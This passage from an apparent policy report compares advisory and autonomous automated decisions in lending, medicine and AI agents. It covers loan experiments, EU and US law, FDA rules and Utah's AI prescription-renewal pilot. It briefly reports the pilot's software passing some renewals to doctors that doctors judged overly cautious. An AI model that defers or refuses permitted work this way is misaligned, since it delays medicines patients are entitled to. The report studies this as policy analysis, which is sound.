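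The underwriters had the ordinary credit score to advise them, but not the software's estimate, so the lender changed the prediction and the decision-maker at the same time. Part of the gain may come from replacing tiers with an equation. If one tier covers default risks from 15% to 25%, borrowers at both ends pay similar rates, although those at the top are much more likely to default. An underwriter who could see the equation's estimate could also have charged them different rates.

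A group of underwriters who saw the estimate but still made the decision would have separated the effects of the two changes. Better prediction would explain the gap if these underwriters had matched the software, while incentives would be the likelier cause if they had still clustered below 125%. Jansen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Costello, Down and Mehta in which human discretion somewhat improved on a machine's recommendations, so we can't assume that a person in this position would only add errors.

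At least one lender has moved from executive to advisory use. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* describes a Chinese small-business lender whose AI model made loan decisions alone until mid-2023. Since then, the model has recommended whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate, and a loan officer has made the final decision after short interviews with the borrower and the employee who brought in the application. The change added both a human decision-maker and new information from the interviews, so either could explain any difference in results. Indarte suspects that algorithms would do worse in small-business lending than in car loans, because more of the relevant information is hard to record.

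### What profit and default rates leave out

Only about 7% of the applications in the car-loan experiment became loans. The lender refused some of the others and lost the bidding on the rest, and Jansen and colleagues had no data on the applicants it refused. Applicants who were refused but would have repaid therefore appear in neither the profit nor the default rate, which is the selective labels problem again. Each side made about the same number of loans, so the software didn't get its lower default rate by making far fewer. But it may have lent to different people, and the results can't show whether it refused more people who would have repaid.

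In this market, a wrongly refused applicant can often borrow from a competing lender. That protection weakens if the other lenders use similar models and refuse the same people.

The missing data also make the experiment harder to check. If the lender assigned applications at random, applicants in both groups should have had similar incomes and credit scores. Indarte points out that testing this requires data on everyone who applied, because the decisions under study determined who became a borrower. Knowing more about how the lender randomised would also help.

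Profit also rises when a lender charges more. The software set interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, which adds about $330 to the cost of an $18,000 loan repaid over six years, or 1.8% of the loan. Higher rates could therefore explain much of the 2.7-point rise in profit, but less than two thirds of it, because many borrowers default or repay early and so don't pay all of the extra interest. The fall in defaults is better evidence that the software assessed risk well, especially since higher interest would normally make defaults more likely.

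### What happened when the economy changed suddenly?

The experiment took place when the economy was fairly stable. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examines what happened to automated car loans during the COVID-19 pandemic, using loan records that US lenders must publish when they bundle loans into securities.

Lenders didn't choose at random which applications to automate, so Khoei looked for credit scores at which a lender abruptly becomes more likely to automate. Suppose a lender automates 40% of applications just below a score of 700 and 60% just above it. Borrowers at 699 and 701 are nearly identical, so a jump in defaults at 700 probably comes from the extra automation. If defaults are 0.4 percentage points higher just above 700, where automation is 20 points more common, the implied effect of automating a loan is 0.4 / 0.2, or 2 percentage points. Khoei compared estimates of this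 kind of effect from before and after the pandemic began.

Khoei found no significant difference between automated and human underwriting before the pandemic. That fits the car-loan experiment, because the jumps in automation that Khoei studied occur at fairly high credit scores, where Jansen and colleagues also found little difference. After the pandemic began, automated loans defaulted more often than loans underwritten by people.

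The types of borrower on each side had hardly changed, but human underwriters made smaller loans, shortened the repayment period and lent less relative to the car's value. Khoei suggests that they also discounted credit scores inflated by payment holidays and anticipated layoffs in the industries that the pandemic hit hardest. The models still used patterns from before the pandemic.

Some of these human adjustments were policy changes. A manager could have set the software to lend less against each car, and it would have applied the new limit to every application the same day. The failure was that nobody changed the rule in time, whereas underwriters could adjust without instructions. Lenders did raise interest rates on automated loans to compensate for the extra risk, and Khoei thinks this may have caused some of the defaults.

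Borrowers near a few credit-score thresholds provide little evidence about riskier ones, so Khoei also compared fully automated lenders with lenders that used both methods. Outcomes worsened more at the fully automated lenders, mainly for borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value. This comparison is weaker because the two groups of lenders may differ in other ways, but it suggests that software loses most in a crisis on the same risky borrowers on whom it gained most in normal times.

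Khoei's result doesn't necessarily make automation a bad choice on average. Suppose software lowers the default rate by 1.6 percentage points in normal years, as in the experiment, and one year in ten brings a shock. With equal lending every year, the default rate on the software's shock-year loans would have to be 14.4 points higher than on the underwriters' to cancel the benefit, which would be a very large gap. But the extra defaults would all come when the lender's other loans were failing too, so a good ten-year average may not help the lender much.

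A lender can reduce this risk by keeping enough underwriters to take over. Lenders that used both methods sent only modestly more applications to people during the pandemic, because existing staff had little spare time and hiring was slow. A lender that had dismissed all its underwriters would presumably have found it even harder to switch to human review.

### When does a score count as a decision?

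A bank can leave the final decision to its staff and still refuse nearly everyone with a poor score. This raised the question in European law of whether such refusals are automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

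The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023). A woman identified as OQ could not get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some that she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but treated the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only provides information and that its customers make the decisions.

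The GDPR requires whoever makes an automated decision to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". If SCHUFA were right that it made no decision, OQ could not have obtained this information from anyone. SCHUFA would not have had to provide it, and the lender could not provide it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The German court that referred the case called this a gap in legal protection, and according to Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision Making under the GDPR*, the CJEU relied on the same reasoning.

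The CJEU closed the gap by treating the calculation of the score as the decision. The law firm Michalsons reports that this applies where a lender or other company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court noted that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that this reading protects people even if they never invoke the article.

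The court treated advice that is almost always followed as what this report calls executive use. That seems right for an applicant whose refusal is certain once the bank receives the score. But a high follow rate doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals, because the bank's staff might have refused most of the same applicants without it.

A German court has since made reliance on scores easier to prove. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the Regional Court of Bayreuth held that if a company pays for an agency's scores, the court will presume that the scores strongly influence the company's decisions, unless someone shows otherwise. This helps applicants, who can't see how a bank uses the scores. But payment is fairly weak evidence of strong influence, since a score that changed only 20 decisions in 1,000 could be worth buying if each change avoided a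 $733 loss.

The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether a national exemption permits SCHUFA's scoring. The German court had serious doubts that it does, because the German law regulates how companies use a score but not how agencies produce it.

### What can a refused customer find out?

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU states that applicants are entitled to an explanation that lets them understand which of their data the company used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it.

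The court suggested telling people how much a change in their data would have altered the result. A refused applicant with an estimated default risk of 14% might learn that the estimate would have been 10% without last year's missed payments. They could challenge the refusal by showing that they had paid on time. They could also use the explanation to game the model, as participants in the Kenyan experiment did when they could see the formula. An explanation of one refusal reveals less than the complete formula, but people can learn more about the formula by comparing their explanations.

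A company can't avoid explaining a decision just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the customer's interest against the company's. The explanation must also cover the process the company actually used. Mondaq's *CJEU Issues Judgment on Balancing the Right of Access* reports that if the result disclosed to the customer differs from the one behind the refusal, the company must explain the difference.

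Austria's data protection authority applied these principles in 2025, in a case against the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy company, Unsere Wasserkraft. KSV1870's automated rating had prevented a customer from getting an energy contract. According to *Austrian authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870* (2025), by noyb, the privacy organisation that represented the customer, the authority found the rating unlawful and ordered both companies to explain their decisions. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* specifies that KSV1870 may not calculate and pass on this customer's scores for use in automated decisions without their consent. The ban is narrower than noyb's headline suggests, because KSV1870 can still score other people, although they could bring similar complaints.

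The SCHUFA test makes it hard for an agency to know when it has made a decision, because that depends on what someone else later does with the score. In a case before Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026), the appellant raised the related question of whether the right to an explanation requires one specific automated decision, or whether it is enough that such a decision may have happened "somehow, somewhere, sometime".

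In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that the exception for contracts applies even when a person could have made the decision instead. Lenders could then rely on the exception with more confidence, and applicants would still have the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

### Reasons for every refusal

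US law gives applicants a right to reasons whether a person or a program made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the main specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

This avoids the hardest question in the SCHUFA case, which was how strongly the lender relied on the score. A lender must give reasons even if a loan officer approves each refusal or refuses someone on instinct. But a reason such as "insufficient income" doesn't tell the applicant how much income would have been enough, and the rule gives the applicant no right to have a person reconsider an automatic refusal.

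### Does a new use need new evidence?

In April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should manage their models with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). It bases the amount of scrutiny a model gets on its materiality, which depends on its *purpose* (what the bank uses it for) and its *exposure* (how much its output matters to the bank's business decisions, for example because it affects a large portfolio).

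Suppose a bank stops showing a default score to its officers and instead uses it to refuse applicants automatically. The score's purpose is still to judge credit risk, and the portfolio is the same size. The score arguably matters more to the bank's decisions once no officer can override it, which would increase its exposure, but the regulators don't list human review as a separate factor. A bank that measured exposure only by portfolio size could conclude that nothing had changed.

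The regulators' guidance on extending a model beyond its original use fits this case better. They advise the bank to consider further analysis of the new use and to review its existing controls. For the bank above, a sensible analysis would include the applicants whom officers used to approve despite their scores, since the automatic rule will refuse them and the bank will no longer see whether they repay.

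SR 26-2 is not binding, and the regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

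The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are changing quickly. But Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes a spring 2026 report in which the OCC expected that banks "may consider expanding" their use of both for "material financial decisions".

In November 2026, the OCC (2026) published a separate framework for its examiners that applies mainly to these systems and names credit decisions among their uses. The OCC suggests classifying risk by the possible consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given the system, and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on technical sophistication. In its example, a simple program with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

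*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a framework that comes much closer to the distinction between executive and advisory use. The framework separates human approval before an action from monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to step in. It also suggests that banks consider whether an action is reversible and reassess a system after a material change. If a bank let an AI agent start refusing loans that its officers used to decide, an examiner could use the framework to ask what evidence supported the change. But the framework is not binding either, so the bank would not violate it by having no such evidence.

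## What changes in medicine when software treats instead of advising?

In medicine, human review can decide whether software counts as a medical device, whereas US bank regulators don't list it as a separate factor when they judge a credit model. A program that shows a doctor a recommendation and the reasons for it may not need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but one that reads a scan or doses a patient by itself is a device, and its maker usually has to produce evidence first.

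### The legal line

The exemption for advice dates from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The law firm Covington lists the four criteria that decision-support software must meet to stay outside device regulation:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or a sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a healthcare professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
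4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that its maker does not intend them to rely primarily on the software.

The third criterion rules out software that advises patients directly. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers.

The fourth criterion comes closest to the distinction between advisory and executive use. Suppose a program recommends a blood thinner for a patient with an irregular heartbeat. If it shows the guideline it followed and the kidney test it used, the doctor may notice that the test is a year old and order another. A program that showed only the drug's name and "94% suitable" would leave the doctor to accept or reject the recommendation without being able to check its basis.

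This test assesses the software's design, though, and reveals little about how doctors use it. A program that displays its reasons can pass even if every doctor clicks "accept" without reading them, and the trials of doctors misled by AI suggest that some would. The US criteria depend on what the software's maker intends, whereas in the SCHUFA case the European court considered how strongly lenders drew on a score in practice.

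### One recommendation, and no time to check it

The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device, so developers had to offer a list of options even when only one made sense. The FDA still reads the law this way, but it now uses "enforcement discretion" and won't enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate".

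The change seems reasonable, because a list of three drugs, two of them unsuitable, gives a doctor no more real choice than a single recommendation. The FDA kept the more important requirement, that the doctor be able to see why the software chose the drug.

The FDA still treats most software for time-critical decisions as a device, but its reasoning has changed. In 2022 it excluded such software under the third criterion. It now relies on the fourth, because a doctor in a hurry may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA still hasn't specified how urgent a decision has to be to count as time-critical.

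Software's advice has much the same effect as a decision when the doctor lacks time to check it. If checking a recommendation takes four minutes and the doctor has one, the doctor, like a loan officer who sees only the score, can override the software only out of habit or on a hunch.

### A sepsis alert: software that interrupts

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a good example because doctors need to treat it quickly. Many hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff when the risk of sepsis looks high. The staff then decide whether to give antibiotics.

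Hundreds of US hospitals adopted one such model, from the records company Epic, before independent researchers had properly tested it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues checked it against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they tested, it would have flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so a busy doctor could easily learn to ignore its alerts.

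Better alerts may save lives, but observational evidence for them is hard to interpret. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS, a machine-learning alert, flagged before they got antibiotics. Adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when none did. But clinicians may have responded fastest on well-staffed wards, where patients would have done better anyway.

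A randomised trial in Saudi Arabia avoids that problem. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues (2024) switched on an alert in 45 hospital wards in random order and compared 60,055 patients admitted before and after. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert. The alert used a crude rule based on blood pressure, breathing and mental state, which suggests that getting staff to look at the patient may matter as much as sophisticated prediction.

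The main built-in limit on a sepsis alert is that it can't prescribe anything. When the model is uncertain, its risk estimate stays below the threshold and no alert appears. Staff can override a false alarm, but a missing alert gives them nothing to override, so even advisory software determines on its own which patients are left out.

### Mammography: software that assigns the readers

In Sweden's breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested software that sets the number of readers for each scan. It scores the scan from 1 to 10, and sends scores of 1 to 9 to one radiologist and scores of 10 to two. It also marks suspicious areas on the riskier scans, but people still decide whom to recall.

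The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this process or to ordinary double reading. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, while the number of readings fell by 44%. False alarms rose from 1.4% to 1.5%.

Finding more cancers doesn't prove benefit, because some might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which appear between screenings and often include those that screening missed. Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. But the researchers did rule out an increase of 20% or more, as they had set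 out to do.

The gain in detection probably came from the advice to the remaining reader, since removing a second reader can't by itself find more cancers. The saving in work came from the automatic assignment. MASAI tested the two together, which suits a clinic that wants to adopt both. A clinic that used the scores to cut readers but hid the marks could not count on the same result.

When the software gives a scan a high risk score, a second radiologist reads it. If the software mistakenly gives a low score, one radiologist still reads the scan and may catch the cancer, so the mistake is much less dangerous than it would be if nobody read the scan. The trial provides no direct evidence for letting scans go unread.

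### Eye screening: software that gives the result

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but early treatment prevents much of the vision loss. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for this damage without a specialist interpreting the images. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist or come back in 12 months.

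Because no doctor would check the result, the maker had to show that the software worked when its intended users ran it. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and an independent reading centre judged the same patients from more detailed images. They had agreed with the FDA in advance that sensitivity had to exceed 85% and specificity 82.5%. The software found 87.2% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others.

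The software wrongly cleared about one in eight patients who had the disease. The damage usually progresses slowly, so another screening a year later gives a second chance to find it, but the software may well miss it in the same eye again.

The software screens adults with diabetes for retinal disease only, and only if they have no earlier diagnosis of it. If the photographs are too poor to judge, it gives no diagnosis and the operator tries again. If that fails, the patient goes to a specialist. In the 2018 study, the software gave a result for 96% of patients whose eyes the reading centre could assess.

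Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring policy value in a later trial. They randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an immediate autonomous exam or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an exam within six months, but only 22% of the second group did. If those who attended were typical, a specialist who never missed a case would find about 22% of the disease in the second group. Software with the sensitivity from the adult study would find about 87% in the first. A less accurate exam can therefore be better for patients if more of them complete it.

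### Insulin: software that treats every five minutes

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin every day, and both too much and too little can kill. An automated delivery system links a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump. Control-IQ, for example, gets a reading every five minutes, predicts glucose half an hour ahead, and raises, lowers or stops the background flow of insulin in response. No doctor could approve each adjustment, because the system gets 288 readings a day.

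The FDA authorised Control-IQ in 2019, after a six-month randomised trial. Sue Brown and colleagues gave 112 people the automated system and 56 a pump and sensor that they managed themselves. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with automation and stayed at 59% without it, a difference of about 2.6 hours a day after adjustment. Neither group had a severe episode of low glucose. One person using automation developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of insulin shortage, after the tube delivering the insulin failed. A fault like this can keep a patient from getting the dose even when the software's prediction is right.

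Yogish Kudva and colleagues (2025) then tested a newer version in 319 people with type 2 diabetes. Over 13 weeks, time in range rose from 48% to 64% with automation and from 51% to 52% in the control group.

Software that doses insulin repeatedly can correct a small mistake at the next sensor reading, because the sensor shows the effect of earlier doses. This helps keep errors from accumulating, even though nobody can take insulin back once it is under the skin. The designers also limited how much harm one prediction can do. Control-IQ gives an automatic correction dose at most once an hour, and each dose is only 60% of what its formula calculates. If it gets no sensor readings for 20 minutes, it returns to the flow rate that the user and their doctor chose earlier.

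That fallback works only if the software detects that it has lost its readings. A plausible but wrong reading is more dangerous, because the software will keep dosing on it until the reading changes or the user notices.

### Utah hands over prescription renewals

A language model has fewer natural limits than an insulin pump, since it can converse about almost anything. Utah is testing whether one can safely renew prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules for a company and gather evidence on whether the rules should change. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service, and the state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026.

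A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The software compares this with a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the patient to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of roughly 190 common drugs included blood thinners and antidepressants as well as vitamins. The state later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

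The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

- In phase 1, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- In phase 2, the software sends renewals itself, and doctors review every one afterwards for the next 1,000 patients.
- In phase 3, doctors review a sample of 5–10% of renewals each month.

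The software moves from advising to acting between phases 1 and 2, although doctors check just as many cases in both. A doctor who spots a dangerous drug combination in phase 1 can stop the prescription, but in phase 2 may have to phone a patient who has already taken the first pill. The pharmacist can still question a renewal in any phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors check only 10% of cases in phase 2, but the signed agreement requires them to review every case.

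#### 250 of what?

Accounts of phase 1 also differ on how many cases doctors must review. The signed agreement counted the first 250 patients, whatever drugs they took, while JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes 250 renewals for each class of drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the state has changed the rule. The pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and the office must still approve the move.

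Under the old count, 250 renewals of blood-pressure tablets could have led to automatic renewals of blood thinners without a doctor ever having reviewed one. The new count prevents this, at least between groups. How much 250 reviewed cases can show about rare harms is a separate statistical question.

#### 91% or 97%?

In May 2026 the state published data from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the rest, the first doctor wanted more information, so a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

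The table applies the published percentages to 100 requests.

| What the software did | What the doctors concluded | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 4 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither approved | 2 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Doctor agreed that it needed attention | 19 |
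| Passed the case to a doctor | Doctor thought this overly cautious | 9 |

The 91% is the better guide to what a handover would change. In phase 1, the first doctor could ask for more information in about six of every 100 requests before the patient got the medicine, but in phase 2 those renewals would go out before a doctor could ask.

The 97% figure favors the software because second doctors reviewed only disagreements, so their opinions could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If they had also rechecked the 91 of every 100 recommendations that the first doctors approved, and had questioned 9% of those, both doctors would have endorsed only about 83 of the 100. That lower figure would reflect differences between doctors as much as the software's performance. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the software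 as often as they agree with each other.

Agreement between the software and the doctor also can't reveal information that both lack. The doctors judged each renewal using the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a kidney problem, both might approve the renewal without knowing about it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses this weakness and considers whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. The later slides list improved requirements on records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot.

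The software's caution may also make patients wait longer for a medicine they need. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. But in its review of the data, which Human Progress reproduces, the state called overcaution appropriate for a new system and said it was not rushing to reduce it. A version tuned to approve more would also need its own review, because the 91% figure comes from the more cautious version.

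#### The medical board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) demanded on 20 April that the state suspend the pilot immediately, and 11 of its 14 members signed the demand. The board's members had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. They argued that each refill is a clinical decision in which a doctor may change the dose or notice a side effect, and that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without being assessed may stay on outdated treatment for years.

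The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that medical specialists had vetted the plan, that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, and that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This was a good answer to any claim that patients were in immediate danger, but a weaker one to the board's main worry, because phase 2 would postpone the doctor's review that made the pilot safe in April until after the prescription goes out.

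The American College of Physicians (2026) also wrote to the board in June that agreement rates alone don't establish that the software is safe to use independently. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the software misses significant problems or harms some groups of patients more than others. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), in JAMA Health Forum, adds that doctors use an expiring prescription to get patients in for a visit, where they may find an unrelated problem. No check of individual renewals would detect the loss of these visits.

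That article also criticised the lack of plans for independent evaluation and for publishing results. The state has since released the first data and started an outside evaluation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had reported after about three months, in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Outside testers had found vulnerabilities when they deliberately tried to misuse the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most benefit measurements for later phases.

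#### Where the pilot stands

As of December 2026, the last confirmed phase is phase 1. Fierce Healthcare reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal seven months after the launch. In July, Doctronic expected to reach fully automated refills soon. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October. According to the state's FAQ as of 24 October, any continuation was up to the office, and the FAQ listed neither an extension nor a move to phase 2.

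The state has gone further with other companies. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reported three more pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Nolla Health, already in the programme, has permission to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it, rather than only renew a doctor's prescription.

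The state describes stricter conditions for pilots that start new treatment. Two doctors must approve each prescription at first. To advance, the software must reach at least 95% agreement with doctors across hundreds of cases and miss no rule that should have stopped it in any of them. Doctronic's agreement lists the rate at which doctors agree with the software among its benchmarks but gives no pass mark. If the state applied the 95% standard to Doctronic, the software would fail if only the first doctor's verdict counted and pass if either doctor's approval were enough, so whether it could act alone would depend on how the state defined agreement with doctors.

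Federal law may still complicate handing treatment decisions to software. A chatbot that treats patients directly and sends prescriptions is hard to fit within the third and fourth FDA criteria, which describe software that gives a professional recommendations to review. Doctronic considers its service part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

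### Who answers for an error?

When software only advises, an injured patient will usually make a claim against the doctor first. In the US, a doctor is negligent if their care falls below the standard expected of competent colleagues and harms the patient. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen, 2019) explains that a doctor risks liability if they follow an unusual recommendation and injure the patient, but is generally protected if they give standard care instead, even if the software was right.

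Doctors therefore have a reason to accept advice that confirms what they would have done and reject advice that doesn't. This protects patients from strange errors but loses the recommendations that could have improved on ordinary care. The incentive may not last, because once most doctors use such software, ignoring it could become negligent. The hospital and the developer may also share liability, but the developer can point out that a trained professional was free to disagree.

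That defence doesn't apply when no doctor was involved. Since 2019, the American Medical Association's policy has been that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses, and carry insurance for it. The maker of the eye-screening software has taken the same position. This seems the right default, because the clinic employee who takes the photographs can't judge the diagnosis, and the developer can find the fault and correct it for everyone.

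Responsibility is less clear in Utah, where every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor even if the software sends it without review. In its FAQ, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy presents this as accountability and says licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". But under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient.

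Patients can still sue, because the agreement preserves their legal remedies. The FAQ requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves, and forbids them to disclaim liability broadly in their terms of service. Doctronic's original terms did disclaim liability, as the JAMA Health Forum article pointed out, but the state has since had them changed. These rules don't specify whose conduct a court should judge. A patient who suffers a bleed after an automatic renewal might have to show that the company designed the software badly, that the doctors wrote a poor protocol, or that the software fell below the standard of a competent doctor.

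Some researchers would treat the software more like a doctor and license it. According to Penn LDI, Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter want Congress to create a national office to license and oversee clinical AI, particularly systems that carry out tasks without supervision. A regulator could then suspend the software's licence, as it can a doctor's. Suspension might prevent further injuries, but it wouldn't compensate patients who had already been injured, so someone with money or insurance would still have to pay them.

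## What changes when a language model acts on its own judgement?

Doctronic's software can only renew a prescription or pass the patient to a doctor. Many companies now let AI agents choose among far more actions.

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a program that treats some of that text as commands. The program gives the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model writes a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model uses the updated text to write the next command. These steps repeat until the model writes a final answer or the program stops it.

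In the lender's automatic system, the prediction and the decision rule are separate. A manager can read the 12% cut-off, change it to 10%, and work out from old applications how many more people the lender would refuse. An agent has no such cut-off to change. Its model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, not for whether a customer is telling the truth. A company can ask the model to write down how likely the customer's story is to be true, but that number may have little connection to what the model then does.

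The company can estimate the cut-off by experiment. Suppose a shop writes 1,000 test complaints, with evidence of damage ranging from none to a clear photograph, and records which ones the agent refunds. If the agent refunds about half of the complaints that staff consider 70% likely to be genuine, and a larger share of those with stronger evidence, its cut-off is roughly 70%. But politer wording or a new version of the model might change the cut-off, so the shop would have to keep repeating the experiment.

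Agents don't quite fit the definition of executive use, because the model applies further judgement before acting. The result for the customer is much the same, though, because nobody at the shop looks at the case before the money moves. The shop also has more kinds of mistake to guard against than the lender. The lender's software can only approve or refuse, so it can make only two kinds of mistake, but nobody can list every email or command that an agent might write.

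### One refund, drafted and then executed

Suppose a customer writes that an $80 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. In the advisory version, a model drafts a reply offering the refund, and an employee checks the order, edits the reply and makes the payment. In the executive version, an agent looks up the order, refunds the customer and sends the reply itself.

| What the model has to judge | What an employee can do about a bad draft | What a bad judgement does when the agent acts |
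|---|---|---|
| Which order the customer means | Notice that there are two | Refunds the wrong one |
| Whether the kettle was really cracked | Ask for a photograph | Pays a false claim |
| Whether the shop's policy covers it | Make an exception for a late complaint | Refuses a deserving customer |
| How much to pay | Remove the delivery charge | Pays too much |
| Where to send the money | Insist on the original card | Pays a stranger |
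| What to promise | Delete the promise | Commits the shop to a free replacement |
| Whether to do anything else | Ignore a suggestion to cancel another order | Cancels it |
| When to ask for help | Step in, having read the draft anyway | Carries on with a guess |

The model may make all eight judgements equally well in both versions. The shop could also have the agent ask an employee before it pays, but the request would probably give the amount and destination ($80 to the card on file) without the evidence for either. The employee could approve it with a click, without opening the order as they would have to do to make the payment themselves.

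### How closely do people watch their agents?

Anthropic has published detailed figures for Claude Code, its agent for programmers. At first, the agent's default settings required a person's approval before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

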